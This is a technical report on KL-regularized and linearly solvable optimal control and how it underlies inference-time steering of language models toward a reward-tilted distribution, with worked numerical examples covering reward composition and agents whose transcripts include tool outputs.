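# KL-Regularized Optimal Control and the Steering of Language Models at Inference

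## The steering problem and the reward-tilted distribution

KL-regularized optimal control is a branch of control theory that took shape in the 2000s. It treats control as changing the probabilities of a random process, and it penalizes the changed process more the further it departs from the original. Researchers have since applied it to language models, where the random process is text generation and the controller raises the probability of texts that score well on some measure. The controller acts at inference time, while the model is running, and doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

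### How a language model writes, and where steering acts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the list of tokens it can produce. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compares released tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) whose vocabularies contain 200,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the procedure draws a special end marker. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far.

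The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix. A language model is therefore also a probability distribution over complete responses, and most of the difficulty in steering comes from moving between this distribution and the distributions over next tokens. The reference model is the frozen model to be steered, usually one that its developer has already tuned to follow instructions.

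Steering a model at inference avoids the need to retrain it. Retraining is expensive, and a developer may have to repeat it for each application, each group of users and each change in the safety rules (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*). It is sometimes impossible because the weights are inaccessible (*Alignment-Aware Decoding*, 2025). Inference-time methods also often carry over from one model to another with little change (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Tokens*, a survey).

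Steering at inference avoids fine-tuning but requires extra computation for every response. It may also produce slightly worse responses. In experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, the strongest inference-time method was best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference model and returns the highest-scoring one. Its results approached those of models fine-tuned for the purpose.

Wang and colleagues sort inference-time methods into prompting, manipulation of the model's internal activations, and decoding, which works on the output probabilities. "Steering" often means manipulating activations by adding a vector to the model's hidden states. The control theory in this report concerns decoding, so here steering means changing the probabilities of tokens and, through them, of responses.

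### Rewards

A reward is a single number attached to a finished response to a given prompt. It may come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or from a classifier that flags harmful text. Very often it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard recipe. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, and training adjusts the scores so that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 equals 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. A response with a one-point lead should win about 73% of comparisons, and one with a three-point lead about 95%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

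The mathematics does not require a high reward to mean a good response. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) used the same framework to sample undesirable outputs from a model on purpose, which is useful for testing it.

### The price of departure

If only reward mattered, the best steered model would always give the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They list translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers have seen training on reward alone make text less fluent and less varied. They also argue that the problem would remain with a perfect reward, because a model that can give only one response is a poor language model, even if that response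 is excellent. The remedy is to penalize departures from the reference model.

The steered model's departure from the reference model is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each response has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of its probability under the steered model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over responses drawn from the steered model, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the steered model often produces responses that the reference model would rarely write. It is infinite if the steered model ever produces a response that has probability zero under the reference model, so steering under this penalty can only redistribute probability among responses that the reference model could already have produced.

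Write p for the reference model, q for the steered model, x for the prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for its reward. The KL-regularized objective is then

J(q) = average of r(x, y) under q − beta · KL(q ‖ p)

and the task is to find the q that makes it as large as possible. Beta is the price of one nat of departure, in units of reward. A small beta makes departure cheap and the steering strong. Its value means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best q as halving beta. Conventions also differ between papers. In the tutorial *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, for instance, beta multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/beta here.

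The objective has an exact optimum, which one can write down in a line:

tilted(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

The tilted distribution gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and divided by Z, the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces this form to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975.

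With a reward model of the kind Lambert describes and beta = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of one response over another by the reward model's predicted odds that a person prefers the first to the second.

### Three responses

Suppose a user complains that a lamp does not work, and the reference model has only three possible replies, each three tokens long.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted, beta = 1 | Tilted, beta = 0.5 |
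|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try again later | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Call the shop | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Try the fuse | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

At beta = 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, which add up to Z ≈ 1.35, and dividing by Z gives the fourth column. At beta = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 403, and Z is about 5.60. Halving beta raises the best reply's probability from 15% to 72%. The middling reply's probability doubles from its reference value at beta = 1 but falls at beta = 0.5, because the stronger tilt increases the best reply's weight even more.

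The average reward is 0.12 under the reference model and 0.63 under the tilted distribution at beta = 1. The KL divergence there is 0.33 nats, so the objective is about 0.30, compared with 0.12 for the unchanged reference model. Always answering "Try the fuse" would get the full reward of 3, but its divergence is the logarithm of 100, about 4.61 nats, so the objective falls to −1.61. At beta = 0.5 the same policy scores 0.70, still below the 0.86 of the tilted distribution for that beta.

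The divergence at beta = 0.5 is 2.84 nats, or 1.48 nats with the two distributions swapped. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit a model to human preferences, pursues the same objective by changing the weights so that the model itself approximates the tilted distribution. Lambert finds that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include the KL penalty, but notes in *Lecture 10* that the training recipes of two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it.

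### The reward comes last and the tokens come first

Steering a frozen model requires sampling from the tilted distribution at inference time. The formula is hard to use directly because it applies to complete responses, while the model generates one token at a time.

Two of the three replies about the lamp begin with "Try", so the reference model gives that word a probability of 0.91 as the first token. Under the tilted distribution, its probability should be 0.82 at beta = 1 and 0.88 at beta = 0.5. Rewards attach to whole replies, so the correct probability of "Try" depends on the reward of every reply that begins with it and on how likely the reference model is to write each one. Zhao and colleagues call the target "non-causal" because sampling its tokens in order requires information about later tokens. For each prefix, that information is the average of exp(reward/beta) over the reference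 model's completions, which control theorists call the prefix's desirability.

With three possible replies, the tilted distribution can be worked out by hand. But the sum Z runs over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gives more than 10^530 strings of a hundred tokens. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) that sampling from the tilted distribution can be computationally intractable without further information.

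Z is the average of exp(reward/beta) over the reference model's responses, so one can estimate it from samples. Chittepu and colleagues do this when they tune the weight of a safety penalty. Rare responses with high rewards make such estimates unreliable. In the lamp example at beta = 0.5, "Try the fuse" accounts for 72% of Z but appears on average once in a hundred draws. Fifty draws miss it about 60% of the time, and the estimate then averages around 1.6 instead of the true value of 5.6.

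We can also sample from the tilted distribution without computing Z. We draw a complete response from the reference model, keep it with probability proportional to exp(reward/beta), and otherwise discard it and draw again. The response we keep follows the tilted distribution exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of draws scales with the largest factor by which the tilt raises the probability of any response. For the lamp, that means about 15 draws on average at beta = 1 and 72 at beta = 0.5, which is tolerable. The method becomes impractical for long responses, because a tilt that at most doubles the probability of each token can multiply the probability of a whole response by two to the power of its length, or about 10^30 for a hundred tokens.

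Practical decoders therefore approximate the tilted distribution. Most adjust next-token probabilities using an estimate of how the text will turn out. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their safety calibration has an exact interpretation for the tilted distribution over complete responses, but becomes a heuristic when a token-by-token decoder uses the same calibrated reward.

### Target, sampling and safety

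Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and they treat failures in the two steps as distinct. Success at both is necessary but not sufficient to support a claim that steered output is safe.

The tilted distribution is optimal for whatever reward is used, so it may be the wrong target if that reward is wrong. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes a true reward that measures quality, but notes that it is unknown in practice and the developer has only a learned substitute. The data for learning that substitute is noisy. In two well-known RLHF studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons. If the score of 3 for "Try the fuse" was a mistake and the advice gives people electric shocks, perfect steering at beta = 0.5 increases the frequency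 of this dangerous reply from 1% of conversations to 72%.

Whether a decoder can sample from the target depends on computation and estimation error, not on whether the reward is a good one. A decoder may miss a well-chosen target badly, and if the target is a bad one, missing it may do less harm than sampling from it accurately.

Sampling from the tilted distribution does not guarantee safe output, even when the reward is right and the sampling is exact. If "Try again later" is the harmful reply and correctly receives a reward of 0, about one user in six still gets it at beta = 0.5. As long as rewards are finite, exp(reward/beta) is never zero, so every response that was possible under the reference model stays possible under the tilted one. For yes-or-no requirements, Korbak and colleagues describe a stricter target that gives forbidden responses zero weight and leaves the relative odds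 of the others unchanged. This removes every forbidden response, provided that the test for what is forbidden never errs. Chittepu and colleagues impose a softer constraint, which keeps the average cost over both prompts and responses within a limit. The average can stay within that limit even if a few prompts draw harmful answers most of the time.

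## Linearly solvable control and what it becomes for text

To sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, a decoder needs the desirability of every prefix it might reach. Control theorists encountered the same quantity in robotics and navigation, where actions also have delayed consequences.

### Todorov's formulation

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. A controller picks an action in the current state, and together they determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step has a cost. The cost-to-go of a state is the expected total cost from there on if the controller acts optimally. Given the cost-to-go of every state, a controller can act well by looking one step ahead and picking the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and expected cost-to-go. The Bellman equation sets each state's cost-to-go equal to that lowest sum. The minimum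 over actions makes the equation nonlinear, and general methods solve it by starting with a guess and improving it repeatedly.

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), changed what counts as an action. Instead of picking from a list of moves such as "left" and "right", the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. The system has passive dynamics, p(x′|x), which are the probabilities of moving from state x to state x′ when nobody controls it. The controller replaces them with its own, u(x′|x), at a price:

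cost of a step = q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) )

The state cost q can be any function of the state. The second term penalizes departures from the passive dynamics and rules out any transition that has probability zero under them.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the tradeoff between state cost and control cost with a coin toss. The passive dynamics are a fair coin, and the state cost is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin alone gives an expected state cost of 0.5 and no control cost. Forcing tails gives no state cost but a control cost of log 2, or about 0.69. The optimal choice is to lower the probability of heads to about 0.27, which gives an expected state cost of 0.27 and a control cost of 0.11, for a total of 0.38.

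### From a nonlinear equation to a linear one

Write v(x) for the cost-to-go. With this kind of cost, the Bellman equation is

v(x) = minimum over u of { q(x) + average under u of [ log( u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ) + v(x′) ] }

Now define z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Todorov calls z the desirability, because it is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since v(x′) = −log z(x′), the two terms in the square brackets merge into a single logarithm:

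log( u(x′|x) / [ p(x′|x) · z(x′) ] )

Its average under u would be a KL divergence if the products p(x′|x) · z(x′) summed to one. They generally don't, so let G(x) be their sum and divide by it, which leaves a correction of −log G(x):

v(x) = minimum over u of { q(x) − log G(x) + KL( u ‖ p · z / G(x) ) }

Only the KL term depends on u. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal controller is therefore

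u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) · z(x′) / G(x)

which multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the state it leads to and then renormalizes. The minimum has disappeared and v(x) = q(x) − log G(x) remains. Changing the sign and exponentiating gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′)

This equation is linear because each unknown z(x) is a sum of other unknowns multiplied by known numbers. In the coin example, z is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 for heads and 1 for tails, so the optimal probability of heads is 0.37/1.37 ≈ 0.27.

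In Todorov's 2009 paper, a simulated car had to climb a hill and park on the other side. Solving the linear equation took about a tenth as long as policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a controller and improving it. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, the same approach approximated shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming.

### Path integral control

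The continuous counterpart is path integral control. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) developed it for systems that drift, receive random pushes and respond to a control force, with a control cost that is quadratic in the force. Kappen wrote the cost-to-go as −λ log ψ, where ψ is the desirability and λ plays the role of beta. This substitution turns a nonlinear differential equation into a linear one, provided that the noise and the control cost match in a way explained below. The solution is an average over random paths of the uncontrolled system, in which high-cost paths get exponentially small weights.

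According to *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012), Kappen and Todorov started independently. Both built on a transformation that control theorists had known for decades but had not used to solve control problems. The two theories agree. Over a short time step, the next states of the controlled and uncontrolled systems have Gaussian distributions with the same spread and different centers, and the KL divergence between these distributions is exactly the quadratic cost of the force.

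### The translation to text

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* and *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* both describe text generation as a Markov decision process. The states are partial texts, and choosing a token always appends it to the text.

Two steps turn the KL-regularized objective into Todorov's cost. The first splits the penalty on the whole response into a penalty at each step, as in Todorov's cost. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the KL divergence between response distributions is the expected sum of the per-token divergences along the steered text. The second step turns maximization into minimization. The objective maximizes reward minus beta times KL, and dividing by −beta gives a quantity to minimize, −reward/beta + KL, which is a terminal cost plus a control cost.

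| Control theory | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State x | Prefix |
| Passive dynamics p(x′∣x) | Reference model's next-token probabilities |
| Controlled dynamics u(x′∣x) | Steered model's next-token probabilities |
| State cost before the end | 0 |
| Terminal cost | −reward/beta |
| Cost-to-go v | −soft value/beta |
| z = exp(−v) | Desirability |

The theory also allows costs at intermediate states, so a classifier could score each sentence as it appears. The desirability of a prefix would then include a factor for each future score.

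*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) reaches the same optimum by optimizing over entire trajectories. It expresses the total cost as one KL divergence over trajectories. The distribution that minimizes it is the passive probability of each trajectory multiplied by exp(−its state costs) and normalized. With the translation above, this is the tilted distribution over complete responses, so choosing tokens optimally and choosing responses optimally give the same steered model.

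### Desirability is an average over unsteered text

With no state cost before the end, the linear equation for a prefix becomes

z(prefix) = Σ p(token | prefix) · z(prefix + token)

and a finished response has z = exp(reward/beta). We can replace each z on the right by its own sum, and repeat until every branch ends in a finished response. Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, a set of lecture slides, unfolds the general equation in this way. The token probabilities multiply along each branch into the probability of a whole completion, and the result is

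z(prefix) = average of exp(reward/beta) over the reference model's completions of the prefix

The average that defines z is over text from the unsteered model. Beta times log z is the soft value, which is the highest value of reward minus beta times KL that any steered model can achieve from that prefix onward. One can therefore find out how well optimal steering would do without steering anything. Kappen, Gómez and Opper call the corresponding result for trajectories surprising.

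The lamp example from earlier has three replies, "Try again later", "Call the shop" and "Try the fuse", and five prefixes are enough to describe it.

| Prefix | Reference probability | Desirability, beta = 1 | Desirability, beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1 | 1.35 | 5.60 |
| Try | 0.91 | 1.21 | 5.42 |
| Call | 0.09 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Try again | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Try the | 0.01 | 20.1 | 403 |

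The first row contains the normalizing constant Z for each beta. The soft values there are log 1.35 ≈ 0.30 and 0.5 · log 5.60 ≈ 0.86, which equal the objective's values under the two tilted distributions.

At beta = 1, the steered probability of starting with "Try" is 0.91 · 1.21/1.35 ≈ 0.82. After "Try", the reference model continues with "the" about 1.1% of the time, and steering raises this to 0.011 · 20.1/1.21 ≈ 18%. The product of 0.82 and 0.18 is 0.15, the tilted probability of "Try the fuse". Once the text reads "Try the", only one continuation is possible, so steering changes nothing. More generally, the controller does not change the reference probabilities wherever all continuations are equally desirable.

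### The martingale property

The linear equation for text means that when the reference model writes the next token, the desirability may rise or fall, but its average after the token equals its value before. A process with this property is called a martingale. In the lamp example at beta = 1, "Call" raises the desirability from 1.35 to 2.72 and "Try" lowers it to 1.21. The average weighted by the reference model's probabilities, 0.09 · 2.72 + 0.91 · 1.21, is again 1.35. Under the optimally steered model, the desirability rises on average, reaching 1.48 after the first token.

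Probability theorists know the optimal controller as Doob's h-transform, which takes a positive function h with the martingale property and multiplies each transition probability by h(next state)/h(current state). The martingale property makes the new probabilities sum to one without further normalization. It also makes the factors cancel along a response. The desirability of "Try" multiplies in one factor and divides in the next, and so on, until only the first and last values remain:

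steered probability of a response = reference probability · exp(reward/beta) / z(prompt)

This is the tilted distribution, since z(prompt) = Z. The cancellation requires the exact desirability at every prefix. An estimate of z usually lacks the martingale property, so a decoder that uses it has to renormalize at each token by amounts that don't cancel.

The same transform now appears in work on other generators. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves that it holds for flow and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or another object in small steps, and *D-DOIT* (2026) proves that it holds for diffusion over discrete symbols. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the diffusion process as a linearly solvable decision process and derives fine-tuning methods from it.

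The h-transform also covers hard constraints. If permitted responses get weight 1 and forbidden ones get weight 0, the desirability of a prefix is the probability that the reference model will complete it in a permitted way. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the transform for text that must follow a grammar and contrasts it with hard masking, which deletes tokens that cannot lead to a permitted text and keeps the relative odds of the others. Both methods exclude forbidden text, but hard masking ignores how likely each prefix is to lead to a permitted text, so the resulting probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose the reference model gives "Try again later" 90% probability, "Call the shop" 9% and "Try the fuse" 1%, and a rule forbids the first reply. The h-transform correctly gives "Try the fuse" 10%, which preserves the nine-to-one ratio between the permitted replies. Hard masking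 keeps "Try" at 91% as the first word, because one permitted reply begins with it, and then forces "the fuse", so that reply appears 91% of the time.

### Noise and control must be interchangeable

The key restriction on this class of problems, given in Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 chapter, is that the controller must be able to bring about exactly the outcomes that can happen by chance. A drone whose motors push it only up and down, in a wind that blows it sideways, falls outside the class.

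The derivation made the KL term zero by setting u equal to p · z/G, which works only if the controller can choose any distribution over the possible next states. If part of the transition is outside its control, the controller cannot match that target exactly, so the minimum stays in the equation and keeps it nonlinear. In Kappen's setting, the condition is that the noise covariance be proportional to the inverse of the control cost, so the control cost is lower in directions with more noise. *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) still makes this assumption to get a linear equation.

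Token sampling satisfies the restriction because the only randomness is in the draw of the next token, and the decoder can set the probabilities of that draw as it likes among the tokens the reference model could produce. The restriction no longer holds once users or tools write part of the text.

Todorov's 2009 paper lists another limitation: the control cost depends on the passive dynamics. Forcing an outcome that has passive probability p incurs a penalty of log(1/p), which is about 13.8 nats for a token with a probability of one in a million. This can be awkward in engineering, because the energy a motor uses has no natural connection with the randomness around it. For a language model, the penalty is meant to depend on the passive dynamics. Todorov's remedy for robots is to scale up the state costs, which in text generation amounts to choosing a smaller beta.

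### Linear does not mean tractable

In Todorov's examples, unlike in text, many routes lead to the same state. A car can reach a given position and speed in many ways, and the solver computes the desirability of that state only once. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) models arm movements with around 20 million states, each with about 50 possible successors. A simple iterative solver solved this model in under two minutes.

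A prefix, by contrast, contains the whole history of the text, so only one path leads to it and the text never returns to it. Prefixes therefore form a tree that branches at every token, and the linear equation has one unknown for each prefix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prefixes of length ten alone. At 10¹⁸ prefixes per second, processing them all would take more than 10²¹ years.

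The methods that made the original class fast don't help here. In the 2006 paper, Todorov finds z as an eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying an initial guess by the same matrix. The number of passes depends on the largest eigenvalue of the part of the matrix that links nonterminal states, and does not grow systematically with the size of the problem. For a tree, this eigenvalue is zero because no state can lead back to itself, and the iteration finishes after about as many passes as the longest response has tokens. But every pass goes through the entire tree, so the calculation amounts to summing exp(reward/beta) over all possible responses.

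Two prefixes that differ by a comma are separate unknowns, even if nearly the same continuations follow. A neural network that predicts desirability can exploit the resemblance, but its predictions are approximate, so the exact results no longer apply to them. *LatticeBridge* (2026) encounters this problem in constrained generation. A small automaton tracks whether the text still satisfies the constraint, and its states recur. But the exact recursion must also track the language model's continuous internal state, which makes it intractable in the paper's implementation. Dvijotham and Todorov warned in 2012 that a linear equation over a high-dimensional space can be hard to solve.

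At each step, however, a decoder needs the desirability of only the tokens it might choose next, not of the whole tree. For a response of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is five million averages instead of 10⁴⁷ or more, and considering only the most likely tokens reduces the number further. Each average can be estimated from sampled completions.

Kappen's paper shows how such sampling can fail. In its example, a particle has to pass through one of two openings in a barrier, and most uncontrolled paths hit the barrier. With 100,000 uncontrolled paths, the estimates of the cost-to-go were off by as much as 6 for some starting points. With 100 paths guided toward the openings and weighted to correct for the guidance, the largest error was around 0.1. The estimates of Z for the lamp showed the same difficulty in text.

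### Combining rewards

Linearity does bring one benefit that survives in a tree of any size. Suppose we have controllers for several problems with the same passive dynamics and the same state costs before the end, which differ only in their terminal costs. Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* shows how to combine them without solving anything new. In terms of text, if a new reward r satisfies

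exp(r/beta) = w₁ · exp(r₁/beta) + w₂ · exp(r₂/beta)

for fixed positive weights w₁ and w₂, then at every prefix

z = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The new optimal controller is a mixture of the old ones. At each prefix, it uses controller 1's next-token probabilities with weight w₁z₁/(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) and controller 2's with the remaining weight. As the text develops, the weight moves toward the controller whose goal has become easier to reach. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, combine controllers that move a simulated robot arm to single points and get one that reaches any point in a rectangle, with no further learning.

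As the rectangle shows, the new reward is a soft maximum of the old ones, high when either of them is high. For complete texts, the mixture is equivalent to choosing one controller at random before the first token, with probabilities proportional to w₁z₁ and w₂z₂ at the prompt, and following it to the end. Combining a controller for helpfulness with one for safety therefore produces some responses steered toward helpfulness and others steered toward safety, whereas a developer usually wants both in the same response.

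The natural way to optimize for both rewards is to add them. The weight of a finished response is then the product exp(r₁/beta) · exp(r₂/beta), but the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Two prefixes, each with two equally likely completions, illustrate the problem when beta is 1.

| | Helpfulness and safety rewards, first completion | Helpfulness and safety rewards, second completion | Desirability for either reward alone | Desirability for the sum |
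|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix A | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 |
| Prefix B | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 10.5 | 202 |

The two prefixes have identical separate desirabilities, but the correct values for the sum differ by a factor of ten, so no formula that uses only the separate desirabilities can get both right. It would also need to account for whether the same completions score well on both rewards. When each reward is a pass-or-fail test, the probability that a completion passes both tests supplies this information, and the desirability for the sum is again an exact weighted sum. But someone has to estimate this joint probability for every pair of tests, and larger groups of tests need their own joint probabilities.

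Saxe and colleagues similarly point out that in ordinary decision processes, the optimal values for two rewards do not generally add up to the optimal value for the sum of those rewards.

Controlled Decoding, which scores prefixes by expected reward, nevertheless claims to combine several rewards at inference without retraining. This works for expected rewards because the average of r₁ + r₂ is the average of r₁ plus the average of r₂. But expected rewards are not soft values. Both prefixes in the table have an expected total reward of 3, so a decoder that adds expected rewards treats them as equally good. The soft values are 3.0 for prefix A and 5.3 for prefix B, so the tilted distribution multiplies prefix B's base probability by a factor ten times as large as prefix A's.

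Expected values give an exact solution to a different linearly solvable control problem. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) replaces the KL penalty with a broader family of divergences and adds a risk-aversion parameter. At one setting of that parameter, the cost-to-go satisfies a linear equation and equals the average cost under the passive dynamics. The optimal controller still multiplies passive probabilities by exp(−cost-to-go), which for text means exp(expected reward/beta). Sums of rewards therefore combine exactly in that problem. However, its objective gives extra weight to high-cost outcomes and measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the steered one, so its optimum is generally not the tilted distribution.

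## Steering as Bayesian inference, and why tools and users break the equivalence

We can derive the tilted distribution through control theory, by minimizing an objective, or through Bayesian inference, by treating the reference model as a prior and updating it on the evidence that the response succeeds. Both methods give the same steered model when the model writes all the text, but they can give very different ones when a tool or a user writes some of it.

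### The success variable

Suppose every finished response takes an imaginary test and passes with probability

P(success | x, y) = exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / beta )

where r_max is the highest reward any response can get. Subtracting r_max keeps the probability from exceeding 1. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of responses that pass:

P(y | x, success) = p(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / beta ) / P(success | x)

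The factor exp(−r_max/beta) appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves the tilted distribution.

In the lamp example at beta = 1, "Try the fuse" always passes, "Call the shop" passes 13.5% of the time and "Try again later" passes 5% of the time. Overall, 6.7% of the reference model's responses pass. "Try the fuse" accounts for 1 percentage point of that, or 15% of all passes. Drawing responses and keeping only those that pass is the exact but often impractical sampling method described earlier. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* introduces the success variable as a hypothetical rejection step. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), the standard tutorial on the subject, puts a test at every time step instead of only at the end.

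The desirability of a prefix is now, up to a constant, the probability that the reference model will pass if it continues from there. This makes it less surprising that the optimal controller depends on an average over unsteered text. Statisticians compute the same kind of quantity, the probability of future measurements given the current state, when they infer a hidden state from noisy measurements.

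*General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) proved the correspondence. Kalman had found decades earlier that the equations for estimating the state of a linear system match those for controlling one, but nobody had extended the match much further. Todorov showed that Kalman's version depended on special features of linear systems, and replaced it with the relation between probabilities and exp(−cost-to-go). Control is the larger class of problems, because only control problems with a linear Bellman equation have a counterpart in estimation.

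Kappen and colleagues used the correspondence to plan with standard inference software. One of their tasks was to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring, one block at a time. They fixed the first and last configurations and inferred the moves between them. The first block could go left or right equally well, and the solution gave both moves the same probability. Exact inference soon needed too much memory, about 15 gigabytes for four blocks on six locations. On larger instances, belief propagation, a common approximation, often failed to converge, but a more elaborate approximation found a correct plan every time.

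### Korbak and colleagues on reward without a KL term

Korbak and colleagues applied this reading to language models, with the reference model as the prior, success as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. The reading is most natural when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and beta is 1, then "success" means that the text is inoffensive, and the tilted distribution is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

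On this reading, distribution collapse happens because without the KL term there is no posterior to approximate. Korbak and colleagues support this by comparing training methods. Maximizing reward alone degrades the text, but Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, does about as well as KL-regularized training. They conclude that the divergence explains why KL-regularized training works, and they question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for language models.

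The collapse result describes the optimum, and a training run that stops before reaching it can keep much of the variety in the model's outputs without a KL penalty. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the 2026 training recipes that omit the KL term. Korbak and colleagues also treat a response as a single object and say that language models have no notion of state. That simplification is harmless for pure text, but states and transitions become essential once an agent calls tools.

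### What a decoder loses by missing the target

The Bayesian reading leads to a short proof that the tilted distribution is optimal. Taking the logarithm of its formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = beta · log Z(x) + beta · log( tilted(y | x) / p(y | x) )

Now substitute this into the KL-regularized objective of any steered model q. The objective is the average under q of r(x, y) − beta · log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ). The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

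J(q) = beta · log Z(x) − beta · KL( q ‖ tilted )

The last term vanishes only when q is the tilted distribution, and otherwise it lowers the objective. The highest possible objective is therefore beta · log Z, and any other policy falls short by

J(tilted) − J(q) = beta · KL( q ‖ tilted )

This shortfall is called the regret. For the lamp at beta = 1, the optimum is 0.30 and the unsteered model scores 0.12, so its regret is 0.18 nats, which equals the divergence of the reference model from the tilted distribution. Always answering "Try the fuse" has a regret of log(1/0.149), or 1.90, because the tilted distribution gives that reply a probability of 14.9%.

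The regret depends on the decoder's divergence from the target, while the objective penalizes its divergence from the reference model. A decoder can stay very close to the reference model and still be far from the target.

Rohatgi and colleagues conclude that maximizing the KL-regularized objective and sampling accurately from the tilted distribution are the same problem. By a standard inequality, if the regret is below 0.02 · beta, the decoder's probability of any event, such as "the reply mentions the fuse", is within 10 percentage points of the tilted distribution's. They also give an example in which algorithms built to search for high reward get less reward than a sampler, even though both have the exact desirabilities.

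### When someone else writes part of the text

A decoder's choice of token fully determines the next prefix. Conditioning on success therefore changes only the token probabilities, which the decoder is free to set. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) explicitly relies on this determinism when it scores a candidate token by the value of the prefix that token produces.

An agent's transcript contains commands from the model, outputs from programs, and answers from users. Conditioning on success by Bayes' rule raises the probability of every token that makes success more likely, regardless of its source. This includes program outputs and user answers, which the model cannot choose.

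An agent can take a safe action or make a bet, and the reference model picks each with equal probability. The safe action always earns a reward of 2. The bet earns 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and the environment determines the outcome. At beta = 1, the average of exp(reward) is 0.1 · 148.4 + 0.9 ≈ 15.7 for the bet and 7.4 for the safe action. Under naive conditioning, the agent therefore bets with probability 15.7/(15.7 + 7.4), or 68%.

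But an agent that can't influence the bet's outcome should value the bet at its average reward, 0.5. The weights are then exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, and the agent bets 18% of the time.

| | Probability of betting | Average reward | KL divergence over actions | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Naive conditioning | 68% | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Fixed environment probabilities | 18% | 1.73 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

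Naive conditioning does worse here than no steering. Among the imagined successes that follow a bet, 94% are wins, but the agent actually wins only one bet in ten. The average reward over all imagined successes is about 3.8.

The error grows as steering gets stronger, which corresponds to a smaller beta. At beta = 0.5, the policy from naive conditioning bets 98% of the time, while the correct policy bets 5% of the time. At beta = 10, their betting rates are nearly the same, at 47% and 46%.

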